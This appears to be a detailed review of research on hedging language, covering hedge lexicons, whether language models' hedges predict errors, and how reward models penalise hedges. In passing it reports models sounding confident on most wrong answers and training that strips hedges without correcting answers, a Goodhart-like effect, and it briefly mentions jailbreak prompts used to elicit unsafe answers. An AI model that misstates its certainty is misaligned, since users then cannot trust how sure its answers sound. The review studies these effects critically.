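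A model using only hedge words scored around zero, even though the number of hedges had a correlation of 0.55. The correlation uses the total number of hedges, whereas the model learned a separate weight for each hedge word, and those weights may have been unreliable because many of the words are rare. Pei and Jurgens attribute the low score to the small share of randomly chosen findings that contain any hedge. That can't be the full explanation, because the model did equally badly on the whole test set, part of which came from the sample with extra hedges. The near-zero score is therefore weaker evidence against counting hedges than it looks.

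The linear model that used all words was just as simple and also ignored word order, yet it reached a correlation of 0.44 on the random findings. Words outside the hedge list must therefore account for a good part of how certain a finding sounds. SciBERT did better, but its correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Some of that must be disagreement between the annotators, which no model could predict.

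The choice of measure can affect what researchers conclude. Earlier studies had found that journalists drop hedges and make science sound more certain than it is. Pei and Jurgens used their best SciBERT model to compare 6,586 findings in abstracts with the same findings in the news, and found that the news versions sounded *less* certain. The news versions were less likely to include the researchers' own doubts ("we suspect"), but they were vaguer about numbers, amounts and probabilities. A list made up mostly of phrases like "we suspect" could therefore lead to a different conclusion about journalists than a list with many words like "roughly".

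### A hedge list under review

At University of California Health, AI systems draft medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and clinicians correct the drafts before signing them. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* studies whether these corrections add or remove hedges.

The study's lexicon combines terms from an earlier study of clinical documents with terms from the CoNLL-2010 competition. After duplicates were removed, three reviewers labelled each of the 536 remaining terms by its effect on certainty, with substantial agreement (0.72, where 0 is chance). They decided that 386 terms made a text more uncertain, 104 were neutral (including "conclusion" and "atypical") and 46 made it more certain (including "definitely" and "100% chance"). So in the reviewers' opinion, 28% of the terms were not signs of uncertainty. The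 study's count of "hedging mentions" still uses the whole list, so it counts "definitely" as a hedge.

In the passages that clinicians reworded, the number of matches rose 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381. The study concludes that clinicians tend to add hedges. This fits earlier interviews, in which some of them described hedging as normal in medicine and mentioned that a phrase like "low suspicion" can offer legal protection.

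However, clinicians added hedges mostly because they wrote more. The reworded passages grew by 43%, from an average of 3.8 words per section of a note to 5.45. The edits barely changed the number of matches per 1,000 words, which went from 29.3 to 30.3. In sections with at least one match, it fell slightly, from about 55 to 53.

The study also scores direction, using the reviewers' labels. Of the 6,568 sections with relevant edits, 3,440 became more uncertain, 2,516 became more certain and 612 did not move either way. This score is better than counting every term as a hedge, but length also distorts it. The list has about eight times as many terms for uncertainty as for certainty, so adding almost any text is more likely to push the score toward uncertainty.

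The most common change was from "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times. "Possibly" clearly expresses more doubt, but the score only records whether a term points toward uncertainty. Presumably both terms do, so the change would count as zero. Most of the other common pairs are hard to interpret. "Or" became "if" 45 times, and "may" became "or" 20 times. Many of these are probably words that happened to be in the same place before and after an edit, rather than real substitutions.

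### How likely is "likely"?

A measure that distinguishes "likely" from "possibly" needs to reflect how much doubt each word conveys, and readers disagree about that. In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recounted in 1964 that their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, although they had all approved the same sentence.

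Defining a hedge doesn't guarantee that readers will interpret it as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns ranges to its probability words, and "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. In a study published in 2009 by the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues, volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the words conveyed. Their estimates tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Their estimates were closer to the panel's intended meanings when the sentence gave the range next to the word.

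More recently, researchers have tried to assign numbers to the hedges that language models use. A 2019 survey asked 123 people about 18 phrases, such as "almost certain" and "about even", but models hedge in many more ways. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* describes a much larger collection. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered 200 questions at five levels, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. Paid online workers then rated 10,000 of the resulting sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each.

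Many of the 50,000 ratings appeared unusable. Some workers gave a score of 100 to sentences in which the model refused to answer, although the instructions said to give 0. The researchers identified a group of workers who always scored refusals correctly and calculated the average and standard deviation of that group's ratings at each level of confidence. They then discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from the group's average for that level. This left 12,762 ratings, about a quarter of the total. Of the 10,000 sentences, 1,622 still had the three ratings needed for the final set.

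If all the workers had rated like the careful group, and their ratings had followed a bell curve, this rule would have kept about 68%. The workers must therefore have varied much more, or had quite different averages. Some were surely careless. But the rule would also exclude an attentive worker who understands "I believe" as 95% when most others choose 70%, so the final set overstates how much readers agree.

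The set is still useful for typical readings. The researchers trained a small model to predict a sentence's average rating, and its typical error was about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5, simply asked for a score, was off by about 14. Predicting how a particular reader will understand a particular "probably" is harder than predicting the average, and there may be no right answer.

### When a count is good enough

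A hedge count is therefore a poor way to judge one sentence or one author, but it can work much better for comparing averages over many texts. For example, readers might find sentences in one newspaper more uncertain than those in another, by 0.2 standard deviations on average. If hedges are related to readers' ratings in the same way in both papers, with the correlation of 0.55, hedge counts should differ by about 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 standard deviations. With 50 sentences from each paper, the standard error of the difference is √(2/50) = 0.2, so chance would often hide a difference of 0.11. With 2,000 from each, it is about 0.03, and the difference would be easy to see.

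The assumption that hedges work the same way in both newspapers is a bigger problem than the sample size. One newspaper might print more interviews, or have an editor who deletes every "perhaps". The safest comparisons are between texts by the same writer on the same task. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, for example, compared each explanation with the one the same model gave for the original version of the same conflict, which largely cancels out the model's general tendency to use "perhaps". They found that models hedged less and sounded more certain when the story was in the third person, and a word count is probably adequate evidence for that kind of shift.

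Hedge counts are less reliable for comparing different writers, even with a huge number of texts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also counted hedges in the reasoning that three models wrote before giving a verdict, with over 3,200 texts from each. Alibaba's QwQ-32B hedged the most, with 3.91 hedges per 100 words. But when another language model rated how seriously each text tested its own conclusion, it found a strong attempt in only 14% of QwQ-32B's texts, compared with 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The rating model agreed only moderately with human raters about what counts as "strong", but the gap is large. Readers may well find QwQ-32B's reasoning tentative, in which case the hedge count matches their impression. But it would be a mistake to infer that QwQ-32B was more open to changing its mind.

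## Do a language model's hedges show when it is likely to be wrong?

A language model's hedges might track its accuracy, so that hedged answers are wrong more often than its other answers. They might also track its internal confidence, which is usually estimated by resampling the model's answers and measuring how consistent they are.

A model can express its internal confidence accurately and still be wrong. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" nine times out of ten when a user asks for the capital of Australia. An answer without a hedge would match that confidence, but the capital is Canberra. Another model could always be right and still misstate its confidence, by answering "Canberra" every time and always adding "possibly".

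### Marker confidence

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, looked at accuracy. They define marker confidence as the share of correct answers among those in which a model used a given marker. For a marker W, a dataset of questions D and a model M:

Conf(W, D, M) = correct answers containing W ÷ all answers containing W

If a model is right 90% of the time when it writes "possibly", then "possibly" has a marker confidence of 90% for that model, whatever the word ordinarily means. Most readers would misjudge how likely such an answer is to be right, but someone with a table of these figures could look it up. The table is only useful if the figures stay about the same on new questions.

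Suppose a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers, of which 160 are correct, and "possibly" in 50, of which 30 are correct. The marker confidences are 80% and 60%. On 100 new questions, it writes "fairly certain" 80 times and is right 60 times (75%), and writes "possibly" 20 times and is right 10 times (50%). The marker confidences are therefore too high by 5 points for "fairly certain" and 10 points for "possibly". The average calibration error, weighted by how often the model used each marker on the new questions, is (80 × 5 + 20 × 10) ÷ 100 = 6 points.

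Liu and colleagues did this with seven models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five smaller open models) and seven datasets covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, medicine and law. Every question was multiple-choice or yes/no, and they prompted the models to include exactly one marker in each answer. If a model left the marker out, they treated "no marker" as a separate marker.

The average error was about 8 points when the table and the new questions came from the same dataset, and about 18 points when they came from different ones. The models were off by about 17 points when they instead gave a number from 0 to 100, which requires no table.

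The 8-point figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that chose its markers at random would do even better. If it got 75% of a dataset right, each marker would have a marker confidence of about 75% on old and new questions alike, so the error would be close to zero even though the markers carried no information. On a dataset where the model got only 55% right, those same marker confidences would be off by 20 points. The real markers behaved partly like this, as their confidence correlated with the model's overall accuracy on each dataset, at 0.76 on average.

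Ranking the markers by accuracy is therefore a better test. Even if all answers become less accurate on harder questions, those marked "almost certainly" should still be right more often than those marked "possibly". On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order, the average agreement between the rankings from two datasets was only 0.21. The most consistent model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37.

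Some of this disagreement could be luck. A marker that appears only 10 times, the minimum for the ranking test, has a margin of error of about 23 points, which is enough to reorder most rankings. But when Liu and colleagues required at least 100 appearances, the average agreement was still 0.21. Raising the minimum also reduced the standard deviation between markers from about 20% of the average marker confidence to about 12%. Common markers therefore seem to have similar accuracy, which makes their ranking unstable.

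Liu and colleagues also criticize the models because only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had any marker with a confidence below 10%. This seems unfair. A model would have to do much worse than random guessing to produce such a marker, since guessing gets half of yes/no questions and a quarter of four-option questions right.

They suggest that differences in difficulty make rankings unstable. For two models, the rank agreement between an easy and a hard mathematics dataset was 0.38 and 0.26. These values are low, but higher than the same models' averages of 0.12 and 0.11 across the seven main datasets, so a shared subject may raise agreement more than a difference in difficulty lowers it.

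### Markers and internal confidence

Liu and Cohan (a different Liu) asked a similar question about internal confidence. They calculated the average resampling confidence for each marker, with 13 models and 11 datasets.

Their rankings were much more stable. Agreement between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B (0.46) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.32).

However, the markers were hard to tell apart by their average confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. The confidence of single sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1 within a dataset, so sentences with very different confidence must often have shared a marker or had none.

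Larger models did show several distinct clusters of markers within this narrow range, so they may have a coarse scale of a few levels. Liu and Cohan also told four of the models in a prompt that they had good insight into their own uncertainty. With this prompt, the differences between markers became even smaller, although earlier work had found that such prompts bring hedging closer to human usage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

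### How both results can hold

Most of the apparent conflict comes from sentences with no hedge. Liu and Cohan also treat "no hedge" as a marker, and it usually helps to hold the ranking together. When they removed it, agreement fell sharply for four of the five models in their main comparison:

| Model | Rank agreement with "no hedge" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
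| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

A small example shows how one item can have such a large effect. Suppose the order on one dataset, from most to least confident, is "likely", "probably", "possibly", and on another it is "probably", "possibly", "likely". The rank correlation is −0.5. Adding "no hedge" to the top of both lists raises it to +0.4, even though the hedges are in the same order as before. The effect is this strong only when the lists are short, so the datasets probably had few markers in common.

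Liu and colleagues' prompt required a marker in every answer. Liu and Cohan's prompt asked for one only when the model was uncertain, so hedging meant something different from not hedging. It seems that models can often make that distinction, but their choice between "likely" and "possibly" carries much less information.

The targets also differ. When a model confidently repeats a mistake, the marker confidence of whatever word it uses falls, but the internal confidence doesn't. Accuracy is noisier than a resampling score because each answer counts as 0 or 1, while a resampling score can fall in between. Liu and Cohan also mostly tested newer models. Among Liu and colleagues' seven models, those with higher accuracy had more consistent rankings (a correlation of 0.75), so improvements in models between the two studies may explain part of the gap.

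### An early hedge count and a later judge

Before either of these studies, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues tried a much simpler measure in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024). They counted the hedge words in a model's answer and called the count In-Dialogue Uncertainty. The words came from a list that Jumayel Islam and two colleagues had made for detecting hedges in informal text. The idea was that a system could withhold answers with too many hedges.

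They tested it on Meta's Llama 2 models, without prompting them to hedge. It failed as a way of finding wrong answers. For models trained with human feedback, the AUC averaged 0.53 over five sets of questions, where 0.5 is guessing. On one set, CoQA, it was 0.43, so correct answers tended to contain more hedges than wrong ones. Semantic entropy, which measures how much resampled answers vary in meaning, averaged 0.69.

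Hedge counts were better at detecting questions that have no answer, such as "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?" The AUC for these was 0.69 before training with human feedback and 0.75 after. A cutoff that caught about half the unanswerable questions also withheld answers to 10% of the answerable ones.

Tomani and colleagues checked whether the question was answerable, not whether the model had made something up, so their description of this as avoiding 50% of hallucinations goes beyond what they tested. A reply like "It's impossible to know, but perhaps he would have liked white" contains a hedge but no made-up facts. The measure was also a count with no correction for length, so longer replies would tend to score higher.

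They also tried it on unsafe answers, obtained with prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards. In most of these tests the AUC was close to 0.5. This isn't surprising, since a model can give dangerous instructions without being uncertain about them.

Hedges in answers can be informative, despite Tomani's result. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They told each model to hedge if it was uncertain, then had another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score how certain each answer sounded. For most models, these scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUC between about 0.70 and 0.78. On average, they did this better than the models' own numerical confidence or token probabilities.

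It's hard to tell how much of the improvement over 0.53 came from replacing a word list with a judge, because the models, the questions and the prompt also changed. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, may also have used more than the hedges. It was given the question along with the answer, and it gets 79% of MMLU-Pro right itself, so it may have given some answers low scores because it detected a mistake.

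The smallest models are another reason for caution. Qwen3-0.6B got only 25% of the questions right, but its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the far more capable Qwen3-32B. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out signs of uncertainty. The judge tended to rate such answers as uncertain, and many were wrong. When they used the consistency of resampled answers instead, the order reversed, with 0.63 for the small model and 0.82 for the large one.

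### Hedges inside reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem before answering, leaves the model far more room to express doubt than a polished answer does, so it might be a better place to look for signs that the answer is likely to be wrong.

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) studied the reasoning traces of two models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two benchmarks. The models solved about 70% of the 4,428 mathematics problems in Omni-MATH, but only about 9% of the 2,088 questions used from Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard questions from many fields.

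The researchers first measured the hedging rate, the share of sentences with at least one word or phrase from a list of hedges. More hedging was weakly correlated with lower accuracy. On Omni-MATH the correlations were −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam they were −0.10 and −0.04, and the −0.04 could easily be due to chance. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness. The list included "should", "would" and "quite", which often express no doubt, and this may have weakened the relationship.

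They then looked at every common word in the traces, whether or not it was a hedge, and divided the accuracy of answers whose traces contained it by the model's average on that benchmark. A ratio of 1 means that the word makes no difference. Averaged over both models and benchmarks, some of the lowest ratios were:

| Word in the trace | Accuracy relative to average |
|---|---|
| complexity | 0.59 |
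| guess | 0.67 |
| stuck | 0.70 |
| hard | 0.72 |
| likely | 0.77 |
| probably | 0.77 |
| possibly | 0.80 |

The ratios varied between models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.5% of the Omni-MATH problems, but only about 30% of those where "guess" appeared in its trace. Claude's accuracy dropped from 69% to about 55%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ratios for "guess" were also below 1, but correct answers were so rare that the margins of error extend nearly to 1.

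Unlike standard hedges, words like "stuck" and "guess" describe how the work is going, which may be why they predict errors better than "could" does (0.91). Other words, such as "position" (0.79) and "involve" (0.74), don't express doubt and may just be common in problems that are hard for the models.

Length also complicates the comparison, because a longer trace is more likely to contain any given word. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about 6 points for every extra 1,000 words of reasoning. Length therefore probably helps explain why even "third" and "linear" have ratios of 0.89 and 0.92, but it is unlikely to explain all of the much lower ratio for "guess". On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy showed no clear relation to length.

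Vanhoyweghen and colleagues turned the results into a rule that predicts an answer is wrong if its trace contains any of the five words with the lowest ratios. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where guessing would get 50%, the rule was correct about 65% of the time on Omni-MATH and 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. A neural network that used 25 such words reached about 68% on Omni-MATH. Adding the hedging rate did not significantly improve the network.

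The rule easily beat the models' self-reported confidence, which scored about 51% on both benchmarks, but the comparison put self-reported confidence at a disadvantage. The researchers turned each reported confidence into a prediction by flipping a coin weighted by it, so a model that always reported about 95% would nearly always get a prediction of "correct". A well-chosen cutoff could have given better predictions from the same numbers. The researchers also selected the words for having low ratios on both benchmarks, so training on one and testing on the other was not a fully independent check.

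In all such comparisons, hard questions may cause both the hedging and the mistakes. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by generating 100 answers to each question and comparing the right and wrong answers to the same question, using smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Even after correction for length, wrong answers had more hedges ("perhaps", "might") and more of what the paper calls thinking markers ("wait", "hmm", "alternatively"). This is better evidence that the words track something about the particular attempt.

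Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict correctness from the markers. Its F1 scores were 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for another. F1 combines the share of correct answers the classifier finds with the share of its "correct" labels that are right. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were correct. If 76% were, labelling every answer "correct" would also give 0.86.

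The words that indicate whether a model is likely to be right may differ between models. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the probabilities models assign to tokens such as "wait" and "therefore" correlate strongly with correct reasoning. These correlations varied with how the models were trained but were stable across model sizes. A word list that works for one model might therefore work for a larger version trained the same way, but it would need retesting on a model trained differently.

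### What one hedge is worth, and what thousands are worth

For a user with a single answer, a hedge is a reason to check, but it says less about the chance of an error than the difficulty of the question does. The five-word rule can be used to illustrate this. If its error rates from the balanced test sets also hold for the full benchmarks, the chances that an answer is correct are roughly:

| | None of the five words | At least one |
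|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 81% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 6% |

A mathematics answer with a warning word in its trace is far more likely to be right than a Humanity's Last Exam answer without one. A user who took the absence of such words as a sign of correctness would be badly misled on that exam. The rankings of hedge words are also too unstable to justify converting "probably" into a percentage or trusting "likely" much more than "possibly". Whether an answer contains any hedge is a safer guide, particularly with a model that doesn't hedge everything.

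An evaluator with thousands of answers and an answer key can establish whether one model's "possibly" answers are wrong more often than its unhedged ones on a particular set of questions. The margin of error for marker confidence is about 5 points with 200 uses of a marker and about 2 with 2,000, which is precise enough for this comparison.

Evaluators have to be careful when combining different sets of questions, though. Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions, getting 90% right and hedging 10% of its answers, and 1,000 hard questions, getting 30% right and hedging 60%. Suppose also that its hedged and unhedged answers are equally accurate within each set. In the combined data, only 39% of hedged answers are right, compared with 72% of unhedged ones. The hedges seem to predict individual mistakes, but they only indicate which set a question probably came from.

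Real models do something similar. In the traces that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues studied, the typical hedging rate was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the correlations within each benchmark were weak. Hedging that tracks subject difficulty can still help someone who doesn't know which subjects are hard for a model. To test whether it also identifies mistakes within a subject, an evaluator needs to compare answers to questions of similar difficulty or, as Wang and colleagues did, several answers to the same question.

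## How does training change the way models hedge?

A language model first learns to hedge by predicting text written by people, who often hedge out of convention. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models that had never been trained on human preferences. It sampled 30 answers to each of a set of questions on familiar and unfamiliar matters, and counted phrases such as "perhaps" and "I don't know". None of the models hedged significantly more on the unfamiliar questions. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia hardly hedged at all, presumably because hedges are rare in encyclopedias. The test used only 10 questions for the Japanese models and 30 for GPT-2, an English model from 2019, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that models start out hedging in the right places and that post-training makes them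 worse at it.

### A penalty that nobody planned

Post-training seems to make hedges rarer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families to show how certain they were. The base models used more hedges than boosters, while the versions trained with human feedback used more boosters than hedges. A GPT-3 version with only supervised fine-tuning still followed the base pattern, which suggests that preference training caused the change.

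Researchers used an open reward model from OpenAssistant to score replies, in 30 common wordings, to questions like "What is the capital of Palau?" Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies that emphasized certainty scored 0.82, and hedged replies scored −1.86. The scale has no natural unit, but the gaps matter because training compares answers. Replies that emphasized certainty scored about 3.2 points lower than plain statements, and hedged replies about 5.9 points lower.

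The reward model had learned from four datasets of chosen and rejected texts. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so these rates gave no sign that people liked boosters. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones.

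This bias is small compared with the reward model's penalty. The test replies were very short, which may have given the hedge more weight than it would have in a full answer. The raters also may not have disliked hedges as such. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine chat models on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and boosted ones 53%. If hedged answers in the preference data were also worse, raters who only cared about quality would have rejected more of them. A reward model can't easily separate these explanations, and either way it learns to associate hedges with low ratings. Training then removes the hedges without correcting the answers, which is close to the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

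Leng, Huang and colleagues found a similar bias toward high confidence scores in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They made two copies of the same answer and added a confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the answer. Models trained on human preferences also rated their own confidence near the top of the scale almost every time, while earlier versions of the same models used more of the scale.

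Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One fine-tunes the reward model on examples in which high confidence earns more on a preferred answer and less on a rejected one. The other leaves the reward model alone. It scores the answer without the stated confidence, compares that score, r, with a running average, and adjusts it using the stated confidence, s, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

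Suppose the average is 2. An answer that scores 3 has an adjusted score of 3.8 if the stated confidence is 0.9 and 2.2 if it is 0.1. For an answer that scores 1, the adjusted scores are 0.2 and 1.8, so high confidence raises the score only when the answer is better than average. The formula never favours moderate confidence, because the adjusted score is highest at complete certainty when an answer is expected to beat the average and at zero confidence when it is expected to fall short. Both remedies nevertheless reduced calibration error compared with ordinary training, at similar accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first cut a Llama 3 model's calibration error by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

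Models still don't hedge most of their wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study from November, found no hedge in 75.3% of them. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedges were so rare that using them to predict errors gave an AUC of only 0.56. When models answered questions that didn't make clear who or what they were about, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 5.7% of these answers mentioned an assumption or the missing context.

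### Removing the penalty from a reward model

The bias in reward models also persists. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2 (a standard test of reward models) and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They think a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

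When a correct answer was hedged, the five reward models preferred it to a direct wrong answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the leading model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 2.4% of the time. The drop was smallest for the OpenAssistant model, at 9.4 points, compared with 22.6 to 30.6 for the newer models. But the OpenAssistant model is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had less accuracy to lose.

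Their correction works on the reward model's activations, the long list of numbers it computes for each answer and then turns into a score:

1. Take many pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge, and record the activations for each.
2. Average the activations of the hedged answers, and do the same for the direct ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the hedging direction, p.
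3. For any new answer with activations h, subtract the part of h that lies along this direction, which gives h − (p · h)p. Compute the score from what is left.

If h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the corrected activations are (0, 4), so the score can no longer depend on the first number in h.

After the correction, the penalty ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points, where a negative value means the hedge slightly helped. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at about 70%, so the correction did not noticeably worsen the reward models' overall performance.

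Ideally, hedges would have become more welcome only on questions that the reward model itself got wrong. In fact they became more welcome everywhere, but more so on those questions. These are the results for MMLU:

| Reward model | Prefers hedged version, question it gets right | Prefers hedged version, question it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B (the leader) | 0.3% → 34.6% | 1.4% → 66.3% |
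| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.2% → 30.4% | 1.3% → 50.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.5% → 37.3% | 4.6% → 58.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 4.2% → 24.9% | 17.7% → 59.4% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 35.9% → 41.7% | 51.4% → 60.8% |

Both columns compare two versions of the correct answer. The pattern was similar on the other three datasets, except that two of the models still favored direct answers on the mathematics questions they got wrong (60.8% and 50.8% of the time).

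A related test suggests that the correction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer to each question and recorded which label each reward model preferred. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer higher confidence on questions where it ranks the correct answer first. After a similar correction, the correlation between the preferred label and getting the question right rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for the leading model. Subtracting half as much left the leading model's correlation at 0.35.

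Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the hedge-corrected reward. Such a model might learn to hedge where it is likely to be wrong, or it might just hedge more. With the correction, the hedged version won between 24% and 45% of the comparisons even on questions that the reward models got right, depending on the model and dataset. Questions that are hard for a reward model are also not necessarily hard for the language model being trained.

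### Rewarding agreement instead of hedges

Developers could also reward hedges directly, most crudely by giving a point for each one. "Possibly" would then earn the same point whether the model gives an answer every time it is asked or only half the time, so the best strategy would be to hedge everything.

A better target is agreement between how sure an answer sounds and how sure the model is. Gal Yona and two colleagues proposed a measure of this agreement in 2024. Another language model rates the decisiveness of each claim, D, from 0 to 1. The confidence, C, is the resampling confidence that Liu and Cohan also used. The claim's score is 1 − |D − C|. If the model is 95% confident, a claim worded with "certainly" scores close to 1, while one worded with "possibly", at a decisiveness of about 0.5, scores about 0.55. For an overall score, researchers sort the answers into ten bins by confidence,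 average the scores within each bin and then average the bins.

A model can raise its score on this measure without hedging selectively. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 overall, while one that put "possibly" in front of every answer would score about 0.55 in the lowest and highest bins and 0.95 in the two middle ones, for an average of about 0.75. A score near 0.75 therefore has to be interpreted together with the hedges themselves.

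### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, applied the idea of agreement to supervised fine-tuning. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, needs only a set of questions, with no correct answers. It builds the training examples from the model's own answers:

1. Sample an answer to a question.
2. Split it into separate claims. (In practice they skipped this step, because at least 98% of the answers made only one claim.)
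3. Estimate the confidence in each claim by comparing it with other sampled answers. If seven of nine don't contradict it, the confidence is 0.78.
4. Choose a hedge from a table based on studies of how people understand such words. It has nine levels, from "impossible" (up to 0.1) through "possible" (0.4 to 0.55) and "quite likely" (0.7 to 0.8) to "certain" (above 0.9).
5. Put the hedge into the answer, either by having another model work it into the sentence or by adding a stock phrase such as "It is quite likely" at the end.

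They did this for ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult set of factual questions, and then fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers. Because these contain the original answers in their original proportions, the model should keep its beliefs and change only how it expresses them.

When the hedge was worked into the sentence, agreement on PopQA rose from 0.52 to 0.71 for one model, from 0.53 to 0.79 for another and from 0.52 to 0.78 for the largest, OLMo 2 13B. Prompting the same models to express uncertainty raised agreement to between 0.55 and 0.59. The gain carried over to two other sets of factual questions, where OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77. That model's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points, depending on the dataset and where the hedge went. The accuracy check only tested whether the right name appeared in the answer, so it would count "It is impossible that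 Woody Allen directed it" as correct if Allen was the director.

The trained model used all nine levels, although its agreement of 0.78 is barely above the score for marking every answer "possibly". It marked 34% of its PopQA answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible", which is the nearest thing to blanket hedging in these experiments. These extreme hedges were partly justified, because the original model got only 24% of the questions right, and the hedges were less common among the answers with poor agreement than among its answers overall. The largest losses came on questions where the model was confident but sounded too unsure, and it marked only 1.8% of its answers "certain".

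The wording would also puzzle many readers. Most people would take the answer "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us" as a denial, though it is the model's best guess. The table gives the right probability, but a person making a guess would say "I'm not sure, but perhaps Bryan Elsley".

Fine-tuning can also make hedges more useful for finding errors. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, most models' default hedges were poorly calibrated, but a fine-tuned model's hedges beat both numerical self-ratings and a resampling measure on a set of questions from web searches.

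### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) separated estimating confidence from choosing words in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. In the first stage, the model learns to give a confidence score after every sentence. In the second, another model turns the scores into hedges and can adapt them to the audience. Liu and Cohan, who worked on this paper, also worked on the resampling study.

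The first stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and training rewards each one for stating a confidence that matches the confidence estimated by resampling, being correct, being calibrated against the facts, and using the right format. Answers that score above the group's average then become more likely.

In the "metacognitive" part, the model also predicts what share of its stated confidences will match the resampled ones. If the prediction is P and the true share is T, then Z = 1 − (P − T)². For answers with above-average agreement, training multiplies that part of the learning signal by 1 + Z, so a perfect prediction doubles it. A prediction of 0.9 when the true share is 0.6 still gives a multiplier of 1.91, so only very poor predictions reduce the multiplier much.

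Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions: half were those on which the model rated the match between its hedges and its confidence highest, and half those on which it rated the match lowest. They then tested on ten datasets, including mathematics and science, with a revised version of the agreement score:

| Average over ten datasets | Llama 3.1 8B: agreement | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: agreement | Accuracy |
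|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With the multiplier | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With the multiplier, numbers rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

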